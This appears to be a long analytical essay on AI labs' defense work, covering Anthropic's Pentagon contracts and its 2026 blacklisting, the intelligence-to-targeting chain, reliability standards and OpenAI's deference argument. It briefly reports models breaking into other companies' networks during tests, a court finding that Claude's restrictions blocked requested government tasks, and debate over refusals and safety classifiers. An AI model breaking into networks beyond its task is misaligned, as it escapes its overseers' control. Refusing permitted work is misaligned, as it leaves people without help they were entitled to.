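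Another commenter thought military work did make AI somewhat more dangerous. This person gave about a 15% chance that something like today's training methods could be enough to keep advanced AI under control. In that case a model's behavior would depend heavily on its training, so training it for lethal or adversarial work could go badly wrong. The concern applies much more to models that a company tunes for war than to an ordinary Claude model that reads intelligence reports.

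Much of the thread was about the contract. One critic noted that nothing in the Palantir announcement limited the work to analysis, and that the US government had run a disinformation campaign about vaccines in the Philippines. An Anthropic employee, who said it had felt personally important to do so, then checked inside the company and reported that the June terms still applied.

This settled what the terms were, but the critics also wanted to know who would enforce them. One replied that American law had not stopped the domestic spying that Edward Snowden exposed, and that Facebook's rules had not kept US agencies from running disinformation campaigns there. The critic argued that if the work was secret and nobody from Anthropic could see it, the contract would not stop an agency determined to break it. The critic suggested letting a few employees check how agencies used the models, and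 publishing every exception, and said that people who work on keeping AI within limits ought to treat this as a test case.

The participants also disagreed about what a refusal would achieve. Tao Lin thought the partnership was probably good, but guessed that slow procurement might delay military AI projects by two years or more if the leading labs stayed out. Someone else guessed that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, would build its own models instead. Claude was still the only model on the military's classified systems in February 2026, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), so a refusal might have mattered for a while. But competitors might have moved faster if Anthropic had stayed out.

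Stephen Fowler found Hubinger's reasoning suspiciously convenient because it meant Hubinger would not have to risk his job. He asked how long Hubinger had spent studying the harm done by American intelligence agencies, and what would change his mind. In Fowler's example, Claude helps compile a list of union sympathizers from social media and phone data, the United States gives the list to a friendly dictator, and the dictator has tens of thousands of people tortured to death. Everything up to the handover could count as foreign intelligence analysis.

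Ben Pace, another commenter, was glad that Anthropic's staff were explaining themselves at all. He found it odd that Fowler objected so strongly to military work when the company was building AI that might kill everyone, which Pace considered far worse.

The thread is a rare direct record of safety staff weighing defense work, but weak evidence of what most of them thought. None of the Anthropic employees who identified themselves criticized the partnership, and any who disliked it had obvious reasons to keep quiet. Hubinger was also judging intelligence analysis under the 2024 terms, and Anthropic's work soon went beyond that.

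### OpenAI's work against drones

A month after the Palantir announcement, OpenAI took on work closer to combat, which it presented as defensive. OpenAI and Anduril jointly announced that AI models would help soldiers detect, assess and respond to hostile drones by combining data quickly and reducing the burden on human operators. OpenAI said the work would protect the lives of American and allied troops and did not involve building systems designed to harm others.

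This is a fairly strong case for defense work. Destroying a drone kills no crew and makes the people it would have hit safer. Even the signers of the 2018 weapons pledge excluded systems that only defend against other weapons.

The distinction gets weaker as the system spreads through an army. Software that recognizes a drone and predicts its path could probably do much the same for a crewed helicopter. Troops who are safe from drones can also attack more freely. And a swarm of drones may leave operators only seconds to respond, so commanders have a strong reason to let the software fire without human approval. People who worry about autonomous weapons may therefore find the defensive work more troubling than it first appears.

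### From an intelligence summary to a strike

Intelligence analysis is even harder to separate from killing, since armed forces use it to find targets. For example, they could use an analyst's study of a warehouse near a foreign port to decide whether to strike it.

| What happens | Likely label |
|---|---|
| The analyst gives a model 400 intercepted messages, photographs and shipping records. The model's summary concludes that the warehouse probably holds missile parts. | Intelligence analysis |
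| The analyst asks where else the same trucks have stopped. The model finds 12 buildings and ranks them by how likely they are to hold missiles. | Intelligence analysis |
| An officer copies the top five onto a list of proposed targets. | Targeting by a person |
| A planner asks the model which aircraft could reach the buildings, and when the fewest people would be nearby. | Operational planning |
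| A lawyer and a commander review the list and approve four buildings. | Human decision |
| Aircraft bomb the four buildings, and the model summarizes photographs of the damage. | Combat, then intelligence analysis |

The model did most of the work of choosing the buildings, though nobody asked it to design or fire a weapon. The planning step might have violated Anthropic's 2024 ban on the use of weapons, depending on how a lawyer read "use". The ranking is harder to classify because it looks like analysis when the analyst asks for it but starts to look like targeting once the officer copies it. Anthropic's two 2026 limits, on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, would not forbid any of these steps, because the warehouse is abroad and a commander approves the strike.

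The first summary could just as easily have gone to a diplomat who used it to prevent a war. Most intelligence never leads to a strike, so it would be wrong to treat every summary as part of a killing. But a developer usually can't tell from the request how a summary will be used. Google employees made a similar objection to Maven in 2018.

Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, raised this problem with Scientific American. He pointed to Lavender and Gospel, systems the Israeli military has reportedly used to generate huge target lists for people to approve. Having a person approve each target provides some of the supervision that campaigners want. But Asaro worries that people come to rely on the software, and he distinguishes approving its choices from checking them carefully.

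When software proposes targets for people to review, the value of that review depends partly on the number of targets. If ten reviewers each work ten hours a day and the software proposes 20 targets a day, they can spend five hours on each. If it proposes 500, they have 12 minutes for each. The contract could describe the work as intelligence analysis in both cases, although human review is a much weaker check in the second.

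### What companies and documents establish

The strongest evidence that the work went beyond analysis comes from Anthropic. In June 2025 it introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for agencies that work with classified information. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* lists strategic planning and operational support alongside intelligence analysis. By early 2026 the company was also naming "operational planning" and "cyber operations" among Claude's current uses, according to AI Spectrum India's *Anthropic reaffirms US defence commitment after cutting off China-linked access*.

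In between, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) cited an unnamed source on how Anthropic planned to loosen its rules. Agencies had used Claude only for tasks like analyzing cyber threats, but under the plan they could use it to conduct cyber operations with a human involved. Claude would also be able to make recommendations about foreign intelligence as well as analyze it. In the warehouse example, that is roughly the move from summarizing the documents to ranking the buildings. The plan also included war games, training materials and test environments where agencies could explore future uses.

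The source said that models had become capable and reliable enough to make this safe. That is a good reason to relax a rule that exists because models make mistakes, but not a rule that exists because a company doesn't want to take part in killing. Anthropic had never said very clearly which kind of rule it had.

Anthropic also changed how it described the work. In June 2024, it announced the contract exceptions with examples about human trafficking and diplomacy. In a 2026 statement about its dispute with the Pentagon, it wrote that it had "supported American warfighters since June 2024". The older wording may have played down the military side of the early work, but the newer wording may exaggerate it, because Anthropic was under pressure to prove its loyalty in 2026.

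The Pentagon had always described the work more broadly. When it announced the July 2025 contracts, its Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) said that commercial AI would help with essential tasks in the "warfighting domain" as well as with intelligence and business systems. In the contract records that Biddle obtained, the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". All four contracts also provided for a two-way exchange of information, which suggests a closer relationship than an ordinary software sale.

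Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told Biddle that engineers were working in lockstep with the Pentagon on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". Her description goes further than the released text. The Pentagon heavily redacted many of the pages, and the contracts show what the companies agreed to develop but not how soldiers used it.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a document in which OpenAI would supply models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. OpenAI said this was an earlier draft and that it had rejected the language. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and a government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then retracted that statement. A later agreement has a section with the same heading as the disputed clause, but the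 government blacked out the text beneath it.

The document is therefore good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but not of what OpenAI accepted. The request makes some sense, since intelligence analysts have legitimate reasons to ask about bombs and nerve agents. But refusals are also one of the few ways a developer can enforce its limits on a network it cannot monitor. The public version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize targets for drone strikes.

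### What depends on unnamed sources

The reports about combat are less certain. On January 3, 2026, American special forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported that they used Claude through Palantir. Nobody has established publicly whether they used it to help plan the raid or for something as minor as summarizing documents.

After the raid, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude, according to Scientific American. The Pentagon claimed that the executive had raised concerns about the operation, which Anthropic denied. If the executive had to ask, Anthropic did not know how one of its most important customers was using its model, a risk the critics on LessWrong had warned about in 2024.

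Two unnamed people also said that American forces were using Anthropic's technology in the war against Iran, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). According to other, more detailed press accounts, officials used Palantir's Maven system, which combined surveillance and intelligence data on a dashboard, to help identify targets in Iran, and Claude sped up the processing of that data. If these accounts are right, the warehouse example is close to what happened, although they do not show how much any particular strike depended on Claude.

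The Pentagon has since been replacing Claude. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the move was nearly complete. The companies that took over the classified work now face the same problem of distinguishing analysis from targeting.

Cyber defense is just as hard to separate from attack. In August 2026, senior NSA officials were arguing that they needed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. The agency was also testing whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks, current and former officials said in *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). One former official thought giving up the model would amount to "unilateral disarmament".

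A model does much the same work for cyber defense as for cyber attack. It reads code, finds a security flaw and works out what an intruder could do with it. An intelligence agency can then fix its own copy of the software, use the flaw against someone else who runs the same software, or do both. It may have to choose, because telling the software's maker about the flaw protects everyone, including the foreign government the agency wants to spy on.

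The reports concern tests, so they do not show that the NSA had used Mythos to attack anyone. Such an attack would not clearly contradict Anthropic's wider aims either, since Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services against autocracies. In 2024 the company forbade "malicious" cyber operations, and it could say that an authorized operation against a hostile government is not malicious. That position may be reasonable, but it justifies attacks on certain targets, and calling the work "cyber defense" obscures the need to argue for them.

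### Whether the models are reliable enough

Even a use that seems harmless can cause harm if the model makes mistakes. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that general-purpose models fall short of the safety standards for defense systems. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticizes the AI industry. Heidy Khlaaf was once a safety engineer at OpenAI.

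Engineers who follow those standards start with a particular use of the system. They find out how much risk society will accept, list the ways the system could cause harm, and collect evidence that the risk stays below the limit. On one common scale, a safety function at the lowest level may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level may fail at most 0.01% of the time. A model that got 98% of its answers right would qualify only for the lowest level, though the comparison is rough because a wrong sentence in a summary is not the same as a failed shutdown valve.

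AI companies mostly test their models on general sets of questions. Khlaaf and West contrast this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against requirements for how and where it will fly. By the same reasoning, a high score on puzzles is little evidence that a model can recognize a missile launcher in a poor photograph. They add that a general model can fail in more ways than software built for one task, and that attackers could tamper with its training data or weights. The Navy's chief information officer recommended against using commercial models in operations because of their security weaknesses.

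Khlaaf and West's deeper complaint is about the AI safety community. In older branches of engineering, safety means that a system does not harm people or its surroundings. They think AI developers replaced this meaning with speculation about what models intend and might become capable of, then used the supposed race with China to excuse lower standards. They also think a democracy, not technologists, should decide how many deaths are acceptable.

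Khlaaf and West are right that a lab's work on catastrophic risk is no evidence that its model is fit for military use. A company can lead the world in research on deceptive AI and still sell a model that misreads satellite images. This is also a problem for Hubinger's distinction, because errors that kill civilians are among the issues he might set aside as distractions from catastrophe. But Khlaaf and West too quickly dismiss the newer concerns about what a model might do on its own. A military has to worry about those as well as about a model's mistakes. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had broken into other companies' networks during tests, and Khlaaf herself cited these incidents to Biddle as a reason to doubt that the labs should help the Pentagon design safeguards.

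Supporters of defense work can reply that people make terrible mistakes too. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because intelligence officers had misidentified the building and their databases did not show that the embassy had moved there. A model that compared the target with recent maps and directories might have caught the error. If better analysis prevents strikes like that one, refusing to provide it could lead to civilian deaths.

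Khlaaf and West reject human performance as a standard for these systems, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Their objection seems too strict when the model only adds a check. If an officer would have bombed the wrong building anyway, a model that also misses the mistake does little harm, provided that nobody checks less carefully because the model is there. The objection is much stronger when the model replaces a person or helps propose targets.

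Fewer mistakes per strike also might not mean fewer deaths. Suppose an army makes 100 strikes and 10% hit the wrong place, for a total of 10 mistakes. If AI cuts the error rate to 5% but also helps the army find enough targets for 400 strikes, there are 20 mistakes. The army might win sooner and save lives that way, or it might just bomb more. Khlaaf and West note that claims about AI reducing civilian casualties are contradictory and that the systems remain untested. Testing them would require people to investigate strikes and count the dead, but The Intercept has reported that the Pentagon cut its civilian protection staff and brought in AI to make assessments.

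## Anthropic's attempt to set limits on military use from inside

A lab that worries about where its intelligence work leads can turn the work down, or take it and try to control what the military does with the model. Anthropic took the work, relying on the argument that a lab can influence military use from inside. The Pentagon tested that argument in early 2026 by demanding that Anthropic drop its two main usage limits.

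### How taking part could give a company influence

The argument describes a chain of causes:

1. A careful company starts supplying the military before its competitors do.
2. The military builds the company's product into its systems, and the product becomes hard to replace.
3. The company uses that position to insist on limits that the military would not have chosen.
4. Other suppliers adopt the same limits, or the government turns them into general rules.

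Without the last step, the company avoids taking part in the uses it forbids but changes little else, because the military can buy the same service from someone else.

A supplier can also influence military use without bargaining. It can train its model to refuse certain requests, and it can warn officers about the mistakes the model tends to make. Employees can make a similar argument for testing the model or negotiating the contract.

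Anthropic's bargaining position is fragile because its influence shrinks unless its model stays well ahead of competitors' models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Pentagon would lose 100 units of value by replacing the model and loses 30 units a year from uses the company's limits rule out. Over three years it would lose 90 units by accepting the limits, so it does better to keep the model, but over five years it would lose 150, so it does better to switch. If competitors improve and the loss from switching falls to 50, the Pentagon does better to switch even if it is planning only two years ahead.

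Unlike an ordinary customer, a government can also threaten the supplier with a penalty, and it has more reason to do so the more it needs the product.

### The position Anthropic had won

In his February 2026 *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks and the first to build custom models for national security agencies. Claude was still the only model on the military's classified systems that month, and Palantir had built it into Maven there.

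The third step also worked for a while, because the company won some limits on military use. Its contracts banned the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei wrote that none of the company's Pentagon contracts had ever included either use.

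It is less clear that the limits restrained anyone. Amodei wrote that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the limits had not held back the military's adoption of Claude. He meant this to reassure the Pentagon, but it also suggests that they had not yet blocked much that the military wanted. The model's own safeguards seem to have had more effect. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the court's finding that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. Stanciuc doesn't say what those tasks were.

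Anthropic had also given up influence over individual operations. Amodei wrote that it had never objected to a particular military operation or tried to limit the use of its models "in an ad hoc manner". A company that keeps to this policy has to rely on general rules written in advance, which may not cover the cases that matter. The distinction between setting general rules and objecting to particular operations may have been hard to maintain in practice, because the court also described a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation that was already under way.

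### What the all-lawful-use clause would have changed

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon also wanted the company to remove its safeguards for the two disputed uses.

A contract with usage limits lets a supplier refuse some lawful uses. Under an all-lawful-use clause, the supplier can object only by arguing that the government has misread the law, and government lawyers are the first to judge whether a use is legal. The supplier also accepts uses nobody had thought of when it signed, as long as they are legal when the government asks for them.

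The difference is clearest in domestic surveillance. The American government can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Suppose an agency buys location data from a million phones and asks a model to list everyone who attended certain protests, along with their employers and the people they met. Even if the agency acquired all of the data legally, Anthropic's limit would forbid the analysis, while an all-lawful-use clause with no further conditions probably would not. Amodei refused the phrase for this reason, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on the negotiators' emails.

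Constantin adds that a European lab would have no stronger protection. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so a lab that wanted to refuse a military use would also have to rely on its contract.

### What Anthropic refused

Amodei rejected the demand publicly on February 26, the day before the deadline. He gave quite different reasons for the two limits.

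He opposed domestic mass surveillance on principle, calling it incompatible with democratic values. He wrote that where it is legal, that is only because the law hasn't caught up with what AI can do with scattered data. He supported lawful foreign intelligence work, so the limit protects Americans but leaves people in other countries with only the protection the law gives them.

His objection to fully autonomous weapons was much more conditional. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defense of democracy, and wrote that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". But he said today's frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to run them, and Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that put American troops and civilians at risk. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to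 make such systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

Amodei's second reason was that, without proper oversight, these weapons can't be relied on to show the judgment of trained troops, and that the necessary guardrails "don't exist today". This objection could still apply if the weapons became reliable. But he barely mentioned his January fear that a handful of people could control a drone army, a danger that more accurate weapons would increase.

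Anthropic refused to supply fully autonomous weapons for now, but offered to help with research that could make them possible later. People who signed the 2018 pledge because they thought a machine should never decide to kill would reject the research offer as firmly as the weapons. The offer makes sense to someone who believes in influence from inside, because the engineers who test a weapon have a say in when it is ready. The Pentagon and Anthropic may have disagreed more about who should decide when such weapons are ready than about whether to build them.

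According to Amodei, the Pentagon had threatened to drop Anthropic, to designate it a supply chain risk, and to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production for national defense. He called the last two threats contradictory because one treats Claude as a danger and the other as essential. They do contradict each other as descriptions of Claude, but both make sense as ways to pressure a supplier that the Pentagon found hard to replace.

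### The objection that a company should not set military policy

*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, as saying the lesson of the dispute was that the military's rules and policies can't be "in the hands of one private company". He also insisted that the military must be able to use software for all lawful purposes "in an unconstrained way".

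Anthropic replies that it never claimed the power to make military decisions. Amodei wrote that those decisions belong to the Pentagon, which could choose contractors who shared its vision. A supplier that declines to sell something leaves the customer free to buy it elsewhere. Anthropic's reply is good when there are several suppliers, but weaker when one company has the only model on the classified network, because its refusal determines, at least for some months, what the military can do with this kind of AI. The argument for influence from inside depends on the company reaching that position, so it is open to Michael's objection.

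The model's own refusals make the objection stronger, because a refusal can stop an officer in the middle of a task, while a contract limit leads to an argument between lawyers. Anthropic had tried to reduce the risk of disruption by promising a smooth handover to another provider and keeping its models available on its proposed terms for as long as the Pentagon needed them. This was responsible, since troops might have been relying on Claude, but it also let the Pentagon fight Anthropic without fearing a sudden loss of service.

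Michael's answer to the risks is thin. Constantin reports that he suggested the free market and conversations with industry could deal with any harms. Anthropic, part of that industry, had raised two possible harms with the Pentagon.

### The designation and the courts

On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. Hegseth relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. He also ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with the company, and President Trump banned Anthropic across the government.

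The courts reached opposite conclusions about much of this.

| | San Francisco, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation | A three-judge panel upheld the other by two votes to one |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | To secure a contract term it considered essential |
| Procedure | Anthropic had no proper chance to respond first | Anthropic received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |
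| Practical effect | Blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | Lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it |

Lin called the designation "illegal and baseless" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), but she did not require the military to keep buying from Anthropic. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI 2026) explains that a customer may reject a supplier's terms, but that the government went further by trying to cut the company off from unrelated business. The government planned to appeal (Stanciuc 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*).

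The Washington judges worried about what Claude might do in a crisis. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing important operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). He added that the President and the defense secretary must decide how to balance the risks. This reasoning complicates efforts to influence the military from inside, because a safeguard that limits what the military can do with a model can also be evidence that the model is a security risk.

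The ruling also means that a company deciding whether to insist on similar limits has to consider losing much more than its contract. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It has an incentive to estimate high in a lawsuit, but even $2 billion would be ten times the $200 million maximum of its Pentagon contract.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse wrote on November 20 that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case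 Next?*, 2026).

The administration was divided. In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick indicated that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune". According to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026), Michael responded that the designation still stood.

### How hard Claude was to replace

By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models. He said the work on Palantir's Maven system had moved months earlier and the remaining work would move by the end of the month. The Pentagon slightly missed its own 180-day deadline, which had passed about a week before he spoke.

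In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the military had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael told reporters that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster, according to Vincent. Both men had reason to say the change went well. Michael was central to the dispute with Anthropic, and Sankar's company sells the system that had to change models.

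Toh and Mullins were still unsure in late October whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude. They cite reports that the military was struggling to remove it from critical systems, but those reports date from March, when the work had barely begun. Better evidence that Anthropic was still useful comes from the National Security Agency, where senior officials argued in August that they needed Claude Mythos Preview for cyber defense.

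If Michael's figure is right, the Pentagon needed about six months to replace most of Claude's classified work. Such a delay was a serious inconvenience during a war, but it was too short to make the government accept terms its leaders strongly opposed.

### What the refusal achieved

Outsiders can't easily tell which safety promises AI companies mean, because most of them cost the companies little at the time. Anthropic's supporters can point out that it gave up its place on the classified networks and risked much of its other business to keep its limits, which is fairly strong evidence that it meant them.

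The dispute also brought the limits to public attention. Before 2026, few people had reason to know what Anthropic's government contracts said about surveillance. Afterward, two courts examined the terms, employees at rival labs wrote in support, and Amodei proposed ending the bulk purchase of Americans' data for surveillance. Anthropic could have campaigned for that without selling to the military, but a supplier that refuses its own customer's demand attracts much more attention than a company that was never involved, as Google found when it left Maven.

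The argument's last step mostly failed. OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted all-lawful-use terms, and the Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic's competitors appear to give it more control over how it uses their models. Toh and Mullins conclude that the Pentagon won the immediate fight. A limit that only Anthropic keeps does not protect Americans from surveillance if an agency can run the same analysis on another company's model.

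A harsher reading is that Anthropic created the problem by taking defense work. It encouraged the military to depend on Claude, which gave the Pentagon a reason to coerce it, and the Pentagon then got what it wanted from others. Hegseth's order covered AI contracts in general, so any lab that wanted one would have faced the same clause. But the harsher reading is partly right, because a lab with no classified work could have declined to sign, and the Pentagon would have had little reason to threaten it.

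For more than a year, Anthropic helped the military learn to use language models and build them into Maven. Its competitors then took over that work without its limits, which may be the larger drawback of Anthropic's decision to work with the military. Amodei thinks democracies need AI for their defense, so he can regard faster adoption as a benefit even without Claude. But someone who supported the contracts only because Anthropic would restrain the military has much less reason to think they were worthwhile.

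Anthropic can also be accused of naivety. It first negotiated its terms in 2024, under a different administration, and the next defense secretary had no attachment to them. A contract offers limited protection against a customer that can blacklist its suppliers. On the other hand, the Pentagon openly demanded that Anthropic remove the terms, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought it could safely ignore them. That counts against a prediction some critics on LessWrong made in 2024, that agencies would quietly ignore the terms because nobody could check.

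The charge of inconsistency is weaker. Anthropic helped plan military operations and then refused two particular uses, which looks arbitrary to a pacifist and disloyal to Hegseth. But the limit on surveillance follows from the rule Amodei set out in January, before the ultimatum. The limit on weapons fits that rule less well, because he defended it mainly on grounds of reliability.

The next company that tries to set limits from inside will probably start from a weaker position. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier might fall behind. The Pentagon now has agreements for classified AI work with eight companies, so none is likely to become as hard to replace as Anthropic was, unless several of them insist on the same limits at once.

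## OpenAI's argument that elected governments should decide

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work on February 27, 2026, hours after the Trump administration moved to cut off Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's limits but argued that elected governments, not AI companies, should decide how armed forces use AI. In 2024 OpenAI had argued only that democracies should lead in AI, which is a weaker claim because a company can want democracies to lead and still refuse much of what a democracy's armed forces ask for.

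### From democratic leadership to military contracts

In *Who will control the future of AI?*, published in The Washington Post in July 2024, Altman wrote that either the United States and its allies or authoritarian governments would shape AI, and that there was "no third option". If authoritarian governments took the lead, he expected them to build new tools for spying and cyberattacks and to force companies to hand over user data. He proposed a US-led coalition that would protect AI companies from theft, build many more data centers and power plants, set rules for exporting chips and models, and develop international norms, partly by talking to China. "We need the democratic — small 'd' democratic — world to win here," he said in Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024).

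The plan resembles the entente that Amodei proposed three months later, but without the military part. Altman wanted infrastructure and trade policy from the government, both useful to his company, but did not propose that OpenAI supply the armed forces.

In October 2024, on the day the White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security, OpenAI (2024) wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that countries with democratic values should understand how it could protect people and deter adversaries. Its examples were mild, such as helping the Pentagon's research agency DARPA defend computer networks. OpenAI's policies barred anyone from using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons. Its own teams reviewed each proposed national security use, so OpenAI itself was deciding at the time which lawful military uses to allow.

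The partnership with Anduril on defense against drones followed in December. On an internal forum, employees doubted that the work could stay limited to drones and asked how OpenAI would keep the technology from being used against crewed aircraft, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*. The company's leaders defended the deal as a way of protecting troops. In Anduril's announcement (2024), Altman added that the partnership would help the national security community "understand and responsibly use this technology". This is a version of the argument for influence from inside, but it doesn't answer the employees' question about what would prevent the military from misusing the technology.

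### The argument for deference

Altman explained the Pentagon deal in a public question session on X, which Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal* reproduces at length. He asked for some sympathy for the Pentagon, saying that the AI industry tells it that AI will decide geopolitical conflicts and that China is rushing ahead, then refuses to help because the industry considers the Pentagon "kind of evil". He did not think the unelected leaders of companies should have as much power as an elected government. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) quotes him as "terrified" of a world in which AI companies act as if they have more power than the government.

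His argument can be laid out like this:

1. Decisions about war and surveillance are exercises of public power.
2. In a democracy, public power should belong to people whom voters can remove and courts can check.
3. Elected governments meet that standard, and AI companies don't.
4. A company that forbids lawful uses of a technology the military needs is making some of those decisions itself.
5. So companies should supply the government for any lawful purpose and leave the limits to the democratic process.

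The argument has force because a private company can use a veto for bad causes as easily as for good ones. If the head of a lab had large investments in a hostile country and refused to let the military use the lab's model to defend an ally, many people who admire Anthropic's limits would want the government to prevail.

Altman made the same argument to his staff at an all-hands meeting on March 3, telling them, "You do not get to make operational decisions" (NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*). Employees might approve of the strike on Iran and disapprove of the invasion of Venezuela, he said, but "you don't get to weigh in on that" (The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn't 'get to make operational decisions'*). He had promised on X to turn the model off if the Pentagon broke the agreed rules, but not if OpenAI disagreed with a lawful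 military decision.

He also suggested that Anthropic might have wanted more operational control than OpenAI did. But Amodei had written two days earlier that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. The two companies' stated positions on individual operations were almost the same. They disagreed about general limits written in advance, and an argument against second-guessing commanders does not show that such limits are wrong.

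Altman also said he moved quickly to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the industry. He asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and opposed Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. Hegseth still formally made the designation four days after the deal. Having another supplier ready probably made it easier for the Pentagon to drop Anthropic. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School, complained that the labs could have stood together but let the administration play them off against one another (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

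### Whether declining a use amounts to governing

Anthropic replied to the fourth step by saying that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. OpenAI had itself turned down military work. It avoided classified work until February 2026 because it did not think its safeguards were ready, and nobody thought it was usurping the Pentagon's authority.

Altman makes exceptions too. According to Semafor, he pledged that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because it would violate the Constitution. He may be right, but he would be following his own reading of the Constitution over the government's.

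The argument for deferring to elected governments also doesn't specify which branch should decide. Congress has passed few laws about military AI, so a contract clause that permits all lawful uses mostly leaves decisions to Pentagon officials and their lawyers. Someone who wanted Congress to decide could just as well ask suppliers to hold back until it did. Because the law lags behind AI, it matters a great deal whether the military has permission or must wait when no law addresses a use, and the case for deference doesn't settle this.

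Secrecy makes the second and third steps harder to defend. Voters can't punish officials for a decision they never hear about. Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety*, published just before the deal, points out that what counts as lawful can depend on classified interpretations, and that a supplier has no practical way to check compliance once its model is used in classified work. The Intercept similarly complained that the public had to take OpenAI's limits on trust.

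### Safeguards as a substitute for contract terms

OpenAI did not defend the deal by deference alone. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it listed three limits of its own: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. It claimed to protect them better than Anthropic had protected its limits, because it did not rely mainly on contract language. It named these other protections:

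- a "safety stack", meaning the model's training to refuse requests and the separate classifiers that check what users ask for, all under OpenAI's control;
- deployment only in data centers, and never on "edge" devices such as drones;
- OpenAI engineers with security clearances who work with the government, supported by cleared safety researchers.

Altman said that if he had to choose between documents and technical safeguards, he would choose the safeguards. That preference is in tension with deferring to elected governments. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, wrote that the company could change the safeguards "at our discretion". The Pentagon has at least agreed to a contractual limit, but if OpenAI adjusts a classifier and an officer's lawful request fails, unelected engineers have made the decision. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*,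 reports that Altman told staff the government would not force OpenAI to override a refusal. The procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman asked which provision would prevail if the safeguards blocked a lawful use, and Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* notes that the answer depends on contract language nobody has published.

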